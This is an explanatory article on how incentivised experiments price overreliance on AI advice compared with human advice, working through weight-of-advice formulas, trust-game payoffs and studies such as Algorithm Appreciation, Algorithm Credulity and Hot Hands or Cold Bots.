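# The cost of overreliance on AI in decision experiments, compared with reliance on people

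## How an experiment puts a price on overreliance

Overreliance on AI means following an AI system's advice, or handing it a decision, when the person's own judgement or information would have given a better result on average over many such decisions. Underreliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting advice, or a delegate, that would have improved the average result. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study both in experiments that give people a task with a right answer or a measurable return, offer them help from an AI, and record what they do with it. In an incentivised task, participants' pay depends on the quality of their decisions, so the cost of either mistake can be measured in money.

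People follow bad advice from colleagues and brokers as well as from AI, so an experiment that offers only AI advice cannot show whether a loss comes from relying on AI in particular or from following advice in general. The more informative experiments therefore add a human-adviser arm, a group that gets the same help from a person, or from a source that the researchers describe as a person. The difference between the two groups in behaviour or payoff is the source effect, which can go in either direction or be zero.

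In *Human Trust in AI* (2026), a survey of experiments from 2020 to 2026, the economist Bernd Irlenbusch points out that laboratories let researchers separate what people believe from what they prefer, and change one incentive or one piece of information at a time. Irlenbusch also warns that use alone is not evidence of good or bad reliance, because someone who accepts every recommendation may be gullible or may have an excellent adviser.

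### The basic experiment

Most of these studies use what psychologists call the judge–advisor system, in which a participant makes a decision, sees advice, decides again and earns money according to how good the last decision was. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 participants to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Each then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight, and guessed again. An accurate second guess earned entry to a raffle for a $10 bonus. Some participants read that an algorithm had computed the estimate from earlier participants' guesses, while the others read that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm only took the average. Because both groups saw the same number, only the label could explain a systematic difference between them.

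The first guess records what the participant would have done without help. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them collected a first guess. Four, some of which used both methods, showed the recommendation together with the task. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the second format because many real decisions never include an unaided attempt, and because people may cling to their first answer. Researchers who use this format need another benchmark, such as a separate group that works without advice.

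These experiments measure reliance, which is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since a person short of time may follow a system they distrust and a confident person may ignore one they trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students gave human teaching assistants and instructors more credit for knowledge and reliability, yet relied more on AI, because asking a person involved social barriers that asking AI did not. Anyone predicting these students' behaviour from a trust questionnaire would have expected the opposite. Economists also use "trust" for the behaviour itself, as Irlenbusch openly does, so studies with "trust" in the title often measure reliance.

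Advice also differs from delegation. With advice, the participant keeps the final say and may accept the recommendation, reject it or move part of the way toward it. Delegation gives another party the right to make the decision. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is a clear example of delegation. Its participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Before ten paid rounds, each participant chose whether their own forecasts or those of a statistical model would determine their bonus in all ten, at $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 and the participants' own forecasts $1.38, so underreliance on the model cost those who kept the decision about 40 cents on average.

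### Weight of advice

Advice on a number allows for half-measures, and researchers need a scale for them. The usual one is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 151 has moved 8 pounds of a possible 20, which gives the advice a weight of 0.4. A weight of zero means that the person ignored the advice, and one means that they adopted it fully. The weight is negative if the person moves away from the advice and above one if they overshoot it. It also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, a first guess of 162, advice of 163 and a final answer of 165 give a weight of 3, although the answer changed by only three pounds. Logg and colleagues dealt with this by resetting weights below zero to zero and weights above one to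 one.

A weight near one looks like surrender. It can be exactly right. Suppose that the first estimate and the advice both miss the truth by random errors that have nothing to do with each other and lean neither high nor low. The weight that makes the final error smallest is then

best weight = V(first) / (V(first) + V(advice))

where V is the variance of each source's errors, the average squared miss. If the adviser is one other person of equal skill, the two variances are equal and the best weight is 0.5, a plain average. If the advice is itself the average of 314 such people's guesses, its variance is 314 times smaller and the best weight is 314/315, or practically one.

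Logg and colleagues ran that comparison with 671 participants. One group received advice from a single person drawn at random from a pool of 314, and the other received advice from an algorithm that combined all 314 estimates. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. Although they relied more on the algorithm, they fell further short of the best weight with it, by 0.66 compared with 0.26 for the person. Someone who saw only the weights of 0.24 and 0.34 might have worried about overreliance on the algorithm, when that group should have relied on it much more.

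Real participants do not know these variances and have to guess them. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) therefore models people as weighing each source by how precise they believe it to be. In the accompanying forecasting game, 69 participants received numerical advice labelled as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When both AI sources gave advice, participants still kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first judgement. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how good the advice was, which cannot be determined from the weight alone.

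### From behaviour to pence

A price needs payoffs. The cost of overreliance is a difference between two of them:

cost of overreliance = expected payoff without the advice − expected payoff with it

A positive cost means that the advice left people worse off. The second quantity compares the two advisers:

source effect on payoff = expected payoff in the AI arm − expected payoff in the human-adviser arm

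In an invented example, a correct answer pays 100 pence. People working alone are right 60% of the time, so they earn an average of 60 pence a question. An AI adviser and a human adviser are each right 50% of the time. Participants follow the AI on 80% of questions and the human adviser on 50%, whether or not the advice is right, and otherwise give their own answer.

In the AI arm, people follow the advice on 80% of questions, which yields 0.8 × 50 = 40 pence, and don't follow it on the other 20%, which yields 0.2 × 60 = 12 pence, so expected pay is 52 pence. In the human-adviser arm it is 25 + 30 = 55 pence. Never following the advice would yield 60 pence, so the AI's advice costs 8 pence and the person's costs 5. Of the 8 pence, 5 are therefore the cost of taking bad advice even from a person, and only 3 come from the source being an AI. Without the human-adviser arm, all 8 would seem to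 come from the AI source.

The same behaviour with better advisers gives a different verdict:

| Both advisers are right | Alone | With the person | With the AI | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 60p | 55p | 52p | −3p |
| 60% of the time | 60p | 60p | 60p | 0p |
| 80% of the time | 60p | 70p | 76p | +6p |

Each group follows its adviser at the same rate in every row of the table. When advisers are right 80% of the time, the AI group earns 6 pence more than the human-adviser group because it follows advice more often. In the middle row, the groups still follow advice at different rates but earn the same. If people follow an adviser at rate f, the adviser is right with probability a, and people are right on their own with probability h, then the cost of following the adviser is 100 × f × (h − a) pence. The rate f scales the cost, and the sign depends only on whether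 the adviser is more or less accurate than the person.

This also explains why the payoff definition is safer than the more common one, which counts a person as overreliant whenever they accept a wrong recommendation. In the bottom row, people accept wrong advice from the AI on 16% of questions and from the person on 10%, so counting accepted errors would show more overreliance in the AI arm, even though that arm earns more. The common definition can also label people overreliant when the advice cost them nothing. In Raees and Papangelis's classification, for example, a participant who was wrong to begin with, saw wrong advice and stayed wrong is overreliant. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) sets out to measure the costs of overreliance as well as its extent, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also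 measures errors of reliance in lost payoff.

The formula uses an expected value because one unlucky forecast does not make following the advice a mistake. For example, one of the forecasts in Logg and colleagues' work concerned sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The advice put the probability at 12%, and the sanctions came on 29 December. The advice scored 1.55 on an error scale from 0 to 2, and anyone who moved towards it from a higher number did worse. To call this overreliance, a researcher has to show that the source was worse than the participant over many questions, or build the task so that the odds are known in advance.

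The example assumes that people follow good and bad advice equally often. If they can tell the two apart, the same rate of following leads to different pay. Suppose that participants still follow the weak AI on 80% of questions, but reject its advice only when it is wrong. They earn 50 pence from the correct advice and 12 pence from their own answers to the questions where they reject it. The total of 62 pence is slightly more than they would earn alone. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general version for yes-or-no decisions, in which rejecting the AI's answer means giving the other one. With an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who accept 70% of its answers, final accuracy can lie anywhere between 40% and 100%. People who accept answers at random average 58%, less than the AI would score alone.

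### Aversion and appreciation

Two findings from the 2010s shaped what researchers expected to see when they compared AI with human advisers. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported five studies showing that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, which became known as algorithm aversion. Participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less likely to stake their bonus on it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Watching a person make larger mistakes did not put them off the person in the same way. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation", finding that participants gave identical advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The weight they gave to algorithmic and human advice was 0.45 against 0.30 when estimating a man's weight, 0.37 against 0.21 when predicting songs' chart positions, and 0.38 against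 0.26 when predicting whether one stranger would be attracted to another. The 119 researchers who tried to predict the attraction result expected people to favour the human advice. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because participants in the 2015 studies who had not yet seen any errors mostly preferred the model or were indifferent, and the 2019 participants never saw how their adviser had performed.

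Later work has mostly asked when each tendency appears rather than which is stronger. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from about 76,000 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied widely with context and was often an artefact of how researchers had studied it. According to MIT Sloan, another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task needs no personal touch. These averages describe preferences, and we can't tell how much a preference harms decisions without knowing how good the advice was. In the two founding papers it was usually good. The model forecast better than the participants in all five of the 2015 studies, and the advice of 163 pounds in the 2019 paper was off by one pound. When advice is this good,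 relying on it more improves decisions, so such experiments are designed to measure the loss from relying on it too little. Measuring the loss from overreliance takes an AI that gives worse answers than the participants could have found for themselves.

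## A trust game with advice from an AI or an expert

Klingbeil and colleagues looked for such a loss in a situation where nobody knows the right answer in advance. They also wanted to know whether people who follow bad AI advice harm others. They used a version of the trust game, in which one player's decision changes another player's income. Guessing a stranger's weight would not have answered the second question, because a bad guess harms only the guesser.

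### The game

The trust game comes from a 1995 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe. In its usual form, as *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) describes it, one player, the trustor, receives $10 and sends any part of it to another, the trustee. The amount sent triples, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, and a trustor who foresees this sends nothing. However, according to *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025), people typically send about half of their money and do better than this reasoning predicts.

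The same three researchers had described their own version a year earlier in a short conference paper, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023; the proceedings misspell two of the names). It reduces each player's choice to two options. The first player either keeps the whole endowment or sends all of it. Any money sent is tripled, and the second player either returns half of the tripled sum or keeps everything. Participants play several rounds for real money, with a new partner drawn at random each time.

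In one round, fixed in advance, the first player gets advice based on the new partner's past choices. Some participants read that the advice comes from an expert. Others read that it comes from an AI, a generative language model that the researchers had instructed to make recommendations from those choices. A control group plays without advice. The conference paper calls the first player the trustee and the second the trustor, which reverses the usual names.

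Schreck and colleagues deliberately left out any story about loans or job applicants. In earlier experiments, changing how the human and the algorithm were described could turn aversion to the algorithm into appreciation. A game without a story avoids some of this effect, but it is unlike most situations in which people consult an AI.

### What a mistake costs

Let E be the endowment and p the probability that the second player returns half. Half of the tripled sum is 1.5E, so

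expected pay from sending = p × 1.5E

pay from keeping = E

Sending is better only if 1.5p is greater than 1, so p must exceed 2/3. At p = 0.6, the partner is more likely than not to share, but someone who sends €10 gets back only €9 on average.

Now suppose that the partner shared in one out of every three past rounds, so the record suggests p = 1/3. Sending then yields 0.5E. A participant who would have kept the money, but follows advice to send it, gives up half of E. Advice to keep can be just as expensive. If the partner has always shared and p is close to 1, sending yields nearly 1.5E, and a participant who keeps the money on the adviser's word loses nearly half of E. With an endowment of €10 the amounts are:

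| Chance that the partner shares | First player's expected pay from sending | Second player's expected pay if the first sends | Better choice for the first player | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | €30 | keep | €10 |
| 1/3 | €5 | €25 | keep | €5 |
| 2/3 | €10 | €20 | either | €0 |
| 1 | €15 | €15 | send | €5 |

The second player earns nothing if the first player keeps the €10, so bad advice affects the two players differently. When the second player shares a third of the time, advice to send costs the first player €5 on average and gives the second player €25. When the second player always shares, advice to keep costs the first player €5 and the second player €15. Together they earn €30 if the first player sends the money and €10 if not. The first player can therefore make the second player poorer only by keeping the money, since misplaced trust makes the second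 player richer.

The table is based on known values of p, but participants have to estimate p from a few past choices. A partner who shared in all three past rounds may not always share. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after k shared rounds out of n is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 4/5 for a perfect record of three. Sending then earns €12 on average, and bad advice to keep costs €2 instead of €5. One shared round out of three gives 2/5, so bad advice to send costs €4. Following bad advice therefore costs less on average than the observed sharing rate suggests, because a short record is weaker evidence against the advice.

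Losses from generosity can also look like mistakes. Suppose that a participant values each euro the partner gains at 20 cents. At p = 1/3, sending is worth €5 in own pay plus 20% of the partner's €25, or €10 in all, the same as keeping the money. Sending costs this person €5 in own pay on average, but it isn't a mistake. Random assignment would spread generous people evenly across the groups, so the comparison between the AI and the expert would still be valid. The absolute amount of overreliance is harder to establish, because some of the measured loss may come from generosity.

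### Overreliance without a right answer

Schreck and colleagues argue that in real life it is often impossible to say beforehand whether someone is trusting an algorithm too much, because the algorithm may be opaque or the question may have no clear answer. The same is true in their game, because nobody can reliably predict the second player's move. Without a right answer to compare against, they treat willingness to follow counterintuitive advice as a sign of overreliance. They judge what is counterintuitive from participants' own assessments and from what most people in the control group do when they see the same record without advice. The adviser appears only once, so participants have no experience showing that it is more reliable than they are. The researchers therefore expected participants to reject at least the most counterintuitive advice.

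Comparison with the control group is a good way to measure what the advice changed. As an invented example, the partner has p = 1/3 and the endowment is €10. If 20% of the control group send the money, 35% do so on the expert's advice and 45% on the AI's, then the expert's advice leads 15 more people in a hundred to send the money, and labelling the advice as AI leads another 10 to do so. Each of these people loses €5 on average, so the average loss per participant from the advice is 75 cents with the expert and €1.25 with the AI. The source effect on payoff is the difference, −50 cents.

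The control group is a weaker guide to the right choice. Players in ordinary trust games send about half their money whether or not it pays, so the majority may well choose wrongly. The game offers a better benchmark because the second players are real participants. Researchers can count how often players with a given record went on to share, and use that proportion as p.

A participant's own assessment can show that they acted against their opinion, but that opinion may have been worse than the advice. Suppose again that the record suggests p = 1/3 and that the adviser recommends sending. Suppose also that the adviser is right with probability a, whichever move the partner is going to make. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the partner will share becomes a/(2 − a), which exceeds the break-even point of 2/3 when a is above 80%. A participant who thinks the adviser is right 90% of the time should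 therefore send the money, even though the record alone favors keeping it.

Eighty per cent accuracy is a lot to expect from an adviser predicting a stranger's next move from a list of past choices. The participant can read the same list, so the adviser can add little except a better reading of it. Schreck and colleagues therefore have a good case that following advice to send is a mistake when the partner has a poor record. The case is much weaker when the decision is close. If the record suggests p = 0.6, a participant leans slightly towards keeping the money, but advice to send it is enough to justify sending even if the adviser is right only 58% of the time. An experiment that counted following the advice as overreliance in both cases would exaggerate the problem.

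When participants state their own assessment also matters. Those who state it after reading the advice may shift it towards the advice, which hides overreliance. Those who state it first may stick to it to look consistent.

### What the experiment found

Klingbeil and colleagues report that just knowing that advice came from an AI caused people to overrely on it. Participants followed the advice even when it contradicted their own assessment and the information they had about the situation. The researchers add that this often led to inefficient outcomes for the person who followed it and undesired effects on third parties.

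In the 2023 paper's game, the obvious third party is the second player. If the harm was a loss of income, it must have come from participants who kept their money on the AI's advice when they should have trusted the second player. Advice to trust an unreliable second player cannot reduce that player's income, although a researcher might also call it undesirable that people who betray others earn more.

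Participants followed ChatGPT's advice more often than a human expert's, according to *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands that builds on the experiment. An expert is a demanding comparison, because people usually give experts' advice more weight than strangers' advice.

The conference paper describes one recommendation that the researchers present as coming from either the AI or an expert, so only the label can explain a difference between the groups. Voorter describes the published experiment a little differently, with one text from human experts and another from ChatGPT that included its reasoning. If the texts did differ, some of the AI's advantage could come from better-written or more detailed advice rather than from its label.

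Irlenbusch lists the result among cases in which users lose money because they cannot judge how reliable a system is. *Algorithm Credulity* (Chevrier, Corgnet and colleagues, 2024), another of these cases, reports a 13% loss in expected earnings. The trust game also points to a loss, but its size depends on how many participants changed their decisions because of the advice and how trustworthy their partners were. The break-even calculation gives only the cost of each mistake.

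### A simplified version at Radboud University

Voorter's February 2026 thesis tested a simpler form of the game and found no difference between the sources of advice. In each round, the 71 participants in the relevant group had €10 and could choose OUT to keep it or IN to turn it into €40 for the partner, who either kept all of it or split it equally. Before choosing, participants saw the partner's last three moves and a recommendation that they believed came from ChatGPT or from another participant.

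Each person received advice 32 times, half from each supposed source. Voorter put a seven-second timer on the second 16 rounds to test whether time pressure changes how people use advice. Participants followed the advice in an average of 9.5 out of 16 rounds when it was labeled with ChatGPT's name and 9.3 out of 16 when it was labeled with another participant's code. Source had no significant effect (F(1, 2268) = 0.36, p = .551), and neither did time pressure or the interaction between the two.

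One table in the thesis gives an overall advice-taking rate of 41.5%, but the counts of rounds give 18.7 out of 32, or 58%. The two figures add up to almost 100%, so the table probably shows how often participants rejected the advice. That would not affect the comparison between the sources. Voorter's 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.73 to 1.18, which at these rates allows for a gap between the sources of roughly seven percentage points in one direction or four in the other. The data are therefore compatible with a modest source effect but not a large one.

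This is weak evidence against Klingbeil and colleagues for several reasons. Voorter was a student with limited means, and of the 71 participants, 69 were between 18 and 24 and 64 were women. Most participants in the wider project were psychology students who received half a course credit. They were not paid the euros shown on the screen, so a bad choice cost them nothing. Participants received advice in every round, which gave them time to stop caring who had sent it, whereas the 2023 design gave advice only once. The experimenters wrote all the recommendations and told participants so only at the end, and it is unclear how many had believed the advisers were real. There was also no real partner whose behaviour could show how much a decision cost.

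Voorter's outcome measure is also a problem because it counted participants as taking the advice whenever their choice matched it, even if they would have made that choice anyway. Someone who ignored the advice and flipped a coin would match it half the time, so a rate of 58% leaves room for only a small influence from either source. Participants played some rounds without advice, but the analysis excluded those rounds. Klingbeil and colleagues included a control group in their design to solve this problem.

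Voorter suggests that the results may differ because the human adviser was a fellow participant in one experiment and an expert in the other. But that should have the opposite effect, since people who prefer ChatGPT even to an expert should prefer it by a wider margin to another student. A more likely cause is the lack of explanations in Voorter's experiment. Its two advisers looked nearly the same on the screen, and neither gave the kind of reasoning that, by Voorter's account, came with ChatGPT's advice in the earlier experiment.

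The stakes also differed. A successful round at Radboud returns €20 on €10, so sending is worthwhile when p is above 1/2, compared with 2/3 in the tripled version. If a partner's record of sharing in two of the last three rounds is taken at face value, sending has a higher expected return than keeping at Radboud and the same expected return in the tripled version. Trusting too little is also the more expensive error at Radboud. Keeping the money from a partner who always shares costs €10, while sending it to one who shares a third of the time costs €3.33 on average. Testing the original finding again would require the tripled version, real partners and real money.

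### Advice that costs someone else

In the trust game, bad advice can hurt both the person who receives it and their partner. Advice to cheat instead benefits the recipient at someone else's expense. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. One participant in ten was paid, at 50 pence per point reported. Honest reports would average 3.5. Some participants first read advice that encouraged either honesty or lying, written by a person or by GPT-J, an early open-source language model.

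People who read no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some were already lying. When participants did not know who had written the advice, the average rose to 4.59 after AI advice to lie and 4.58 after human advice to lie. Both kinds of advice increased the amount claimed by about 30 pence per person, at the researchers' expense, and the source made practically no difference. Advice to be honest had no effect, whoever wrote it. Without the human-written advice, the experiment would have seemed to show that AI corrupts people. The comparison suggests instead that people welcome an excuse to lie, and that an AI can supply one as well as a person can.

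The results matched closely partly because Leib and colleagues had trained GPT-J further on their human advisers' advice, so the model was in effect imitating them. Participants who had to guess the source were right 49.93% of the time. But even telling participants the source made no difference, since the average report after AI advice to lie was 4.61 when they knew and 4.59 when they didn't. In the trust game, knowing that the advice came from an AI did change behaviour. A likely reason is that the die-roller already knows the truth and needs only permission to lie, whereas the first player in a trust game doesn't know what the partner will do and can imagine that the AI does.

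Other people seem to accept AI advice as an excuse for selfishness about as much as human advice. In an experiment in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could spend their own money to punish real people who had acted selfishly. They punished selfishness less if the person had received selfish advice and more if the person had ignored advice to be generous. They held people who followed an AI more responsible than people who followed a human, but punished both about equally.

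The evidence on generosity is less uniform. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, compared human and AI advice in games that set self-interest or caution against the common good. An earlier version (2024) reports that players who received human advice cooperated more, put more into a shared pot, gave more to others and were more willing to pay for the advice. However, human advisers appealed more to social norms, while the AI discussed risk and strategy, so players may have responded to the arguments rather than to who was making them.

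The newest experiment used live conversation instead of written advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. Taken at face value, AI advice reduced donations by £4.60 per winner, with £2.10 due to getting advice at all and £2.50 due to getting it from an AI rather than a person. However, none of these differences was statistically significant. There was moderate evidence of no difference between AI and human advice, and weak evidence of no difference between AI advice and no advice.

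Participants nevertheless rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The AI also affirmed what they planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for people. Only 64% of those who talked to a person believed that they had, which makes the comparison less clear, but the result for donations held when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who believed it. They favour the explanation that the advice hardly differed. When advisers named an amount to donate, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for people. When asked directly what it would do with the prize, the same model chose to give all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, however, it adapted to the person it was advising and recommended about what another participant would have.

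## The same poor predictions from a person or an algorithm

In the trust game, nobody knows in advance which move is right, and the wording of the advice may have differed between the two advisers. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking for predictions they can score and giving every participant the same advice. Chevrier and colleagues did this in a laboratory experiment for *Algorithm Credulity*. Participants received poor advice from either a human adviser or an algorithm, and they were more likely to follow it when it came from the algorithm. Chevrier and colleagues call this uncritical reliance on faulty algorithmic advice "algorithm credulity" and report that it reduces expected earnings by 13%.

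As in Logg and colleagues' experiments, the advice is identical whichever source it is attributed to, which isolates the effect of the source. In those experiments, the advice was good, so relying more on the algorithm helped people. When the advice is poor, the same tendency costs them money.

Even when the advice is identical, participants may respond differently to an algorithm's label because of their beliefs about what algorithms are good at, some of which are sensible. The experiment therefore measures the whole effect of the source, including any reasonable belief that algorithms predict better than people. Such a belief may excuse participants for following the poor predictions, but they still lose money by doing so.

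### What a 13% loss could mean

The paper's abstract gives the loss as a percentage without a baseline, and two baselines fit. If algorithm credulity means relying on faulty algorithmic advice, the natural comparison is with people who don't rely on it at all. But Irlenbusch says that people follow the algorithm more often than the human and earn less as a result, which suggests that the baseline is the group advised by a human.

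The difference matters a great deal. Suppose that people are right with probability h on their own, that the advice is right with probability a, and that they follow the algorithm at rate A and the person at rate P, whether or not the advice is right. Then

loss compared with ignoring the advice = A(h − a) / h

loss compared with the human-adviser arm = (A − P)(h − a) / (h − P(h − a))

In the earlier invented example, participants earned 60 pence a question alone, 55 pence with weak advice from a person and 52 pence with equally weak advice from an AI. The AI's advice therefore cost them 8 pence a question (13%) compared with ignoring it, and 3 pence (5%) compared with getting the advice from a person.

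The second loss is never larger than the first. Moving from the first fraction to the second subtracts P(h − a) from both the loss and the baseline it is divided by, which makes any fraction below one smaller. So under either reading, the source effect, meaning the loss due to the algorithm's label, was at most 13% of what participants would have earned with the human adviser.

If the source effect is the full 13%, either the advice was very bad or people followed the algorithm much more than the person. The next table shows how much more, again for invented participants who are right 60% of the time on their own and follow the human adviser on half of the questions.

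| The advice is right | Pay with the person | Pay with the algorithm, if 13% lower | How often people must follow the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 55p | 48p | more than always, so impossible |
| 40% of the time | 50p | 44p | 83% |
| 30% of the time | 45p | 39p | 70% |
| 20% of the time | 40p | 35p | 63% |

A 13% source effect is impossible when the advice is only slightly worse than people's own judgement, however much more often they follow the algorithm. When the advice is wrong four times out of five, following the algorithm on 13 more questions in a hundred is enough to produce that effect. An experimenter can therefore change the percentage by changing the quality of the advice, even if people's attitude to algorithms stays the same. The 13% doesn't carry over to other tasks. The finding most likely to carry over is that people followed the same bad advice more readily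 when it came from an algorithm.

### Why strange advice might seem more credible from an algorithm

Chevrier and colleagues propose that people are more likely to find poor, unpredictable advice credible when it comes from an algorithm. A person who gives erratic forecasts seems to be guessing, whereas an algorithm could be using a pattern that no human would notice.

Bayes' rule shows how this could work even if people start with the same opinion of both advisers. Suppose that a participant thinks each adviser has a 50% chance of being skilled, and that an unskilled adviser gives puzzling advice half of the time. The participant expects a skilled person to give puzzling advice only 10% of the time and a skilled algorithm to do so 40% of the time. After one puzzling forecast,

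chance that the person is skilled = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 17%

chance that the algorithm is skilled = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5) = 44%

The same forecast greatly lowered the participant's opinion of the person but barely changed their opinion of the algorithm. The participant made no error in reasoning, and the belief that an algorithm's strange forecast may still be good has some basis, since strong chess programs do play moves that puzzle good players. That belief is wrong when the algorithm is bad and its strange forecasts are just noise.

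Mathieu Chevrier's page at Côte d'Azur University reports that, in the same project, the more complex people thought an algorithm was, the less they checked whether it deserved to be believed (their "epistemic vigilance") and the more willing they became to follow its wrong advice. This fits the explanation, because people don't expect surprises from a simple rule and so see one as a mistake, but they may see a surprise from a complicated system as insight.

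A simpler explanation is that people think algorithms are better at predicting, whatever the advice looks like. This would also explain Logg and colleagues' results, in which people relied more on an unremarkable estimate of a man's weight when it came from an algorithm. The two explanations differ on sensible-looking advice. In the example above, a forecast that isn't puzzling raises the person's chance of being skilled to 64% and the algorithm's to only 55%, so under the earlier explanation people should prefer the human adviser when the advice looks ordinary. If they think algorithms are better in general, they should prefer the algorithm whether or not the advice is puzzling. An experiment that gave both kinds of advice from both sources could distinguish the explanations, and Logg and colleagues' results suggest that a general belief in algorithms is at least part of the reason.

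### The same track record from an AI, a person or dice

People who excuse an algorithm's strange behaviour might also excuse its failures. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) collected evidence on this from 900 people recruited online, keeping 810 after removing the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%. Each participant saw the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, and decided after each one whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success. One group learned that the sequences were the results of an AI's stock predictions, another that they were the results of a person's predictions, and a third that they came from rolls of dice.

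All three descriptions were true. In a preparatory phase, Herold and colleagues gave ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot the price movements of a randomly chosen stock over five trading days and asked whether the stock would rise or fall on the sixth. They gave online participants the same task and paid them 4 pence for each correct prediction. For the dice, they simulated rolls and counted a roll as a success if it beat a threshold. They used only sequences that appeared in all three sources.

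In the main experiment, participants received £1.50 for taking part. One of their 24 decisions, drawn at random, earned another 75 pence if it was correct. Smaller bonuses for later questions brought the maximum to £3.00, and participants earned £2.29 on average for about 14 minutes.

Every sequence had a mirror image with successes and failures swapped. This let Herold and colleagues measure how strongly each person reacted to a good record. They took how often the person counted on success after mostly successes and subtracted how often the person did so after mostly failures. The average difference was 61 percentage points for human forecasters, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice.

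The gap between the person and the AI is small, and the evidence for it is mixed. A test that compared one average per participant found no significant difference. A regression on all 19,440 decisions did find one, but it assumed that everyone within a group reacts equally strongly to success. People probably differ in this, and ignoring those differences makes the gap look more certain than it is. The gap between the dice and the two forecasters is large and significant in both tests.

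The small gap is in the direction expected from Chevrier and colleagues' explanation. After a sequence of mostly failures, the odds that a participant counted on the AI's next forecast were about a fifth higher than for a human with the same record. That is a difference of about three percentage points, since people in this experiment counted on the next forecast a little over 20% of the time after mostly failures. After mostly successes, participants favoured the human by about two points. A track record, good or bad, seems to affect reliance on an AI slightly less than reliance on a person.

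Three points is a small amount of forgiveness compared with the table above, where a 13% source effect required a gap of 13 points even when the advice was wrong four times out of five. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that people judge an AI much as they judge a person when they can see its successes and failures. Irlenbusch reports a related finding by Chevrier, Fidanoski and Teixeira, in which people choosing between algorithmic forecasters looked mainly at expected payoffs and paid less attention to how often or how badly each forecaster had erred. Most of the harm from trusting AI too readily may occur when people have no usable record of its performance.

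Herold and colleagues also tested whether the order of outcomes mattered, by comparing sequences whose successes came late with the same sequences reversed. With dice, late successes made people about 14 percentage points less likely to count on another success. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of luck is due to end. The order made almost no difference for the AI and the human forecasters. They conclude that people treat an AI as "quasi-human", more like someone with skill than like a mechanical device.

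These results don't show who made mistakes, a question Herold and colleagues deliberately left aside. The right answer is easy to work out only for the dice. Participants knew that the threshold stayed the same within a sequence but not what it was. If every threshold from one to six is equally likely, the chance of another success is about 70% after six successes in eight rolls and about 60% after five. After mostly failures it is below half. A careful participant would therefore always count on the dice after mostly successes and never after mostly failures, a difference of 100 percentage points in how often they did so. The actual difference was 30, so participants made too little use of the dice's record, which was the most informative of any source's.

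With stock predictions it is harder to lose money this way. If a forecaster is only guessing, the next forecast is right half of the time, so either answer pays the same on average. Someone who is too impressed by a lucky AI loses nothing in this task, but could lose money by acting on that belief elsewhere. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015), whom Herold and colleagues cite, found that people will pay for predictions of plainly random outcomes after a short run of correct ones.

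The last part of the experiment tested whether success and failure change people's choice of source. Many sequences had occurred more than once in the preparatory phase, sometimes with a success as the ninth outcome and sometimes with a failure. Herold and colleagues could therefore give half of the participants real ninth outcomes that agreed with most people's answers, and the other half real ninth outcomes that disagreed. In the AI group, the first half averaged 16.5 correct answers out of 24 and the second half averaged 8. Participants then learned their scores and chose whether a final sequence should come from an AI or a human.

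In the AI group, 65% chose the AI again after a good score and 47% after a bad one. In the human group, 25% chose the human again after a good score and 12% after a bad one. The gap between good and bad scores was 18 points for the AI and 13 for the human, and these gaps did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore found no evidence that people punished the AI for a bad result more than they punished the person, as algorithm aversion would predict, or less.

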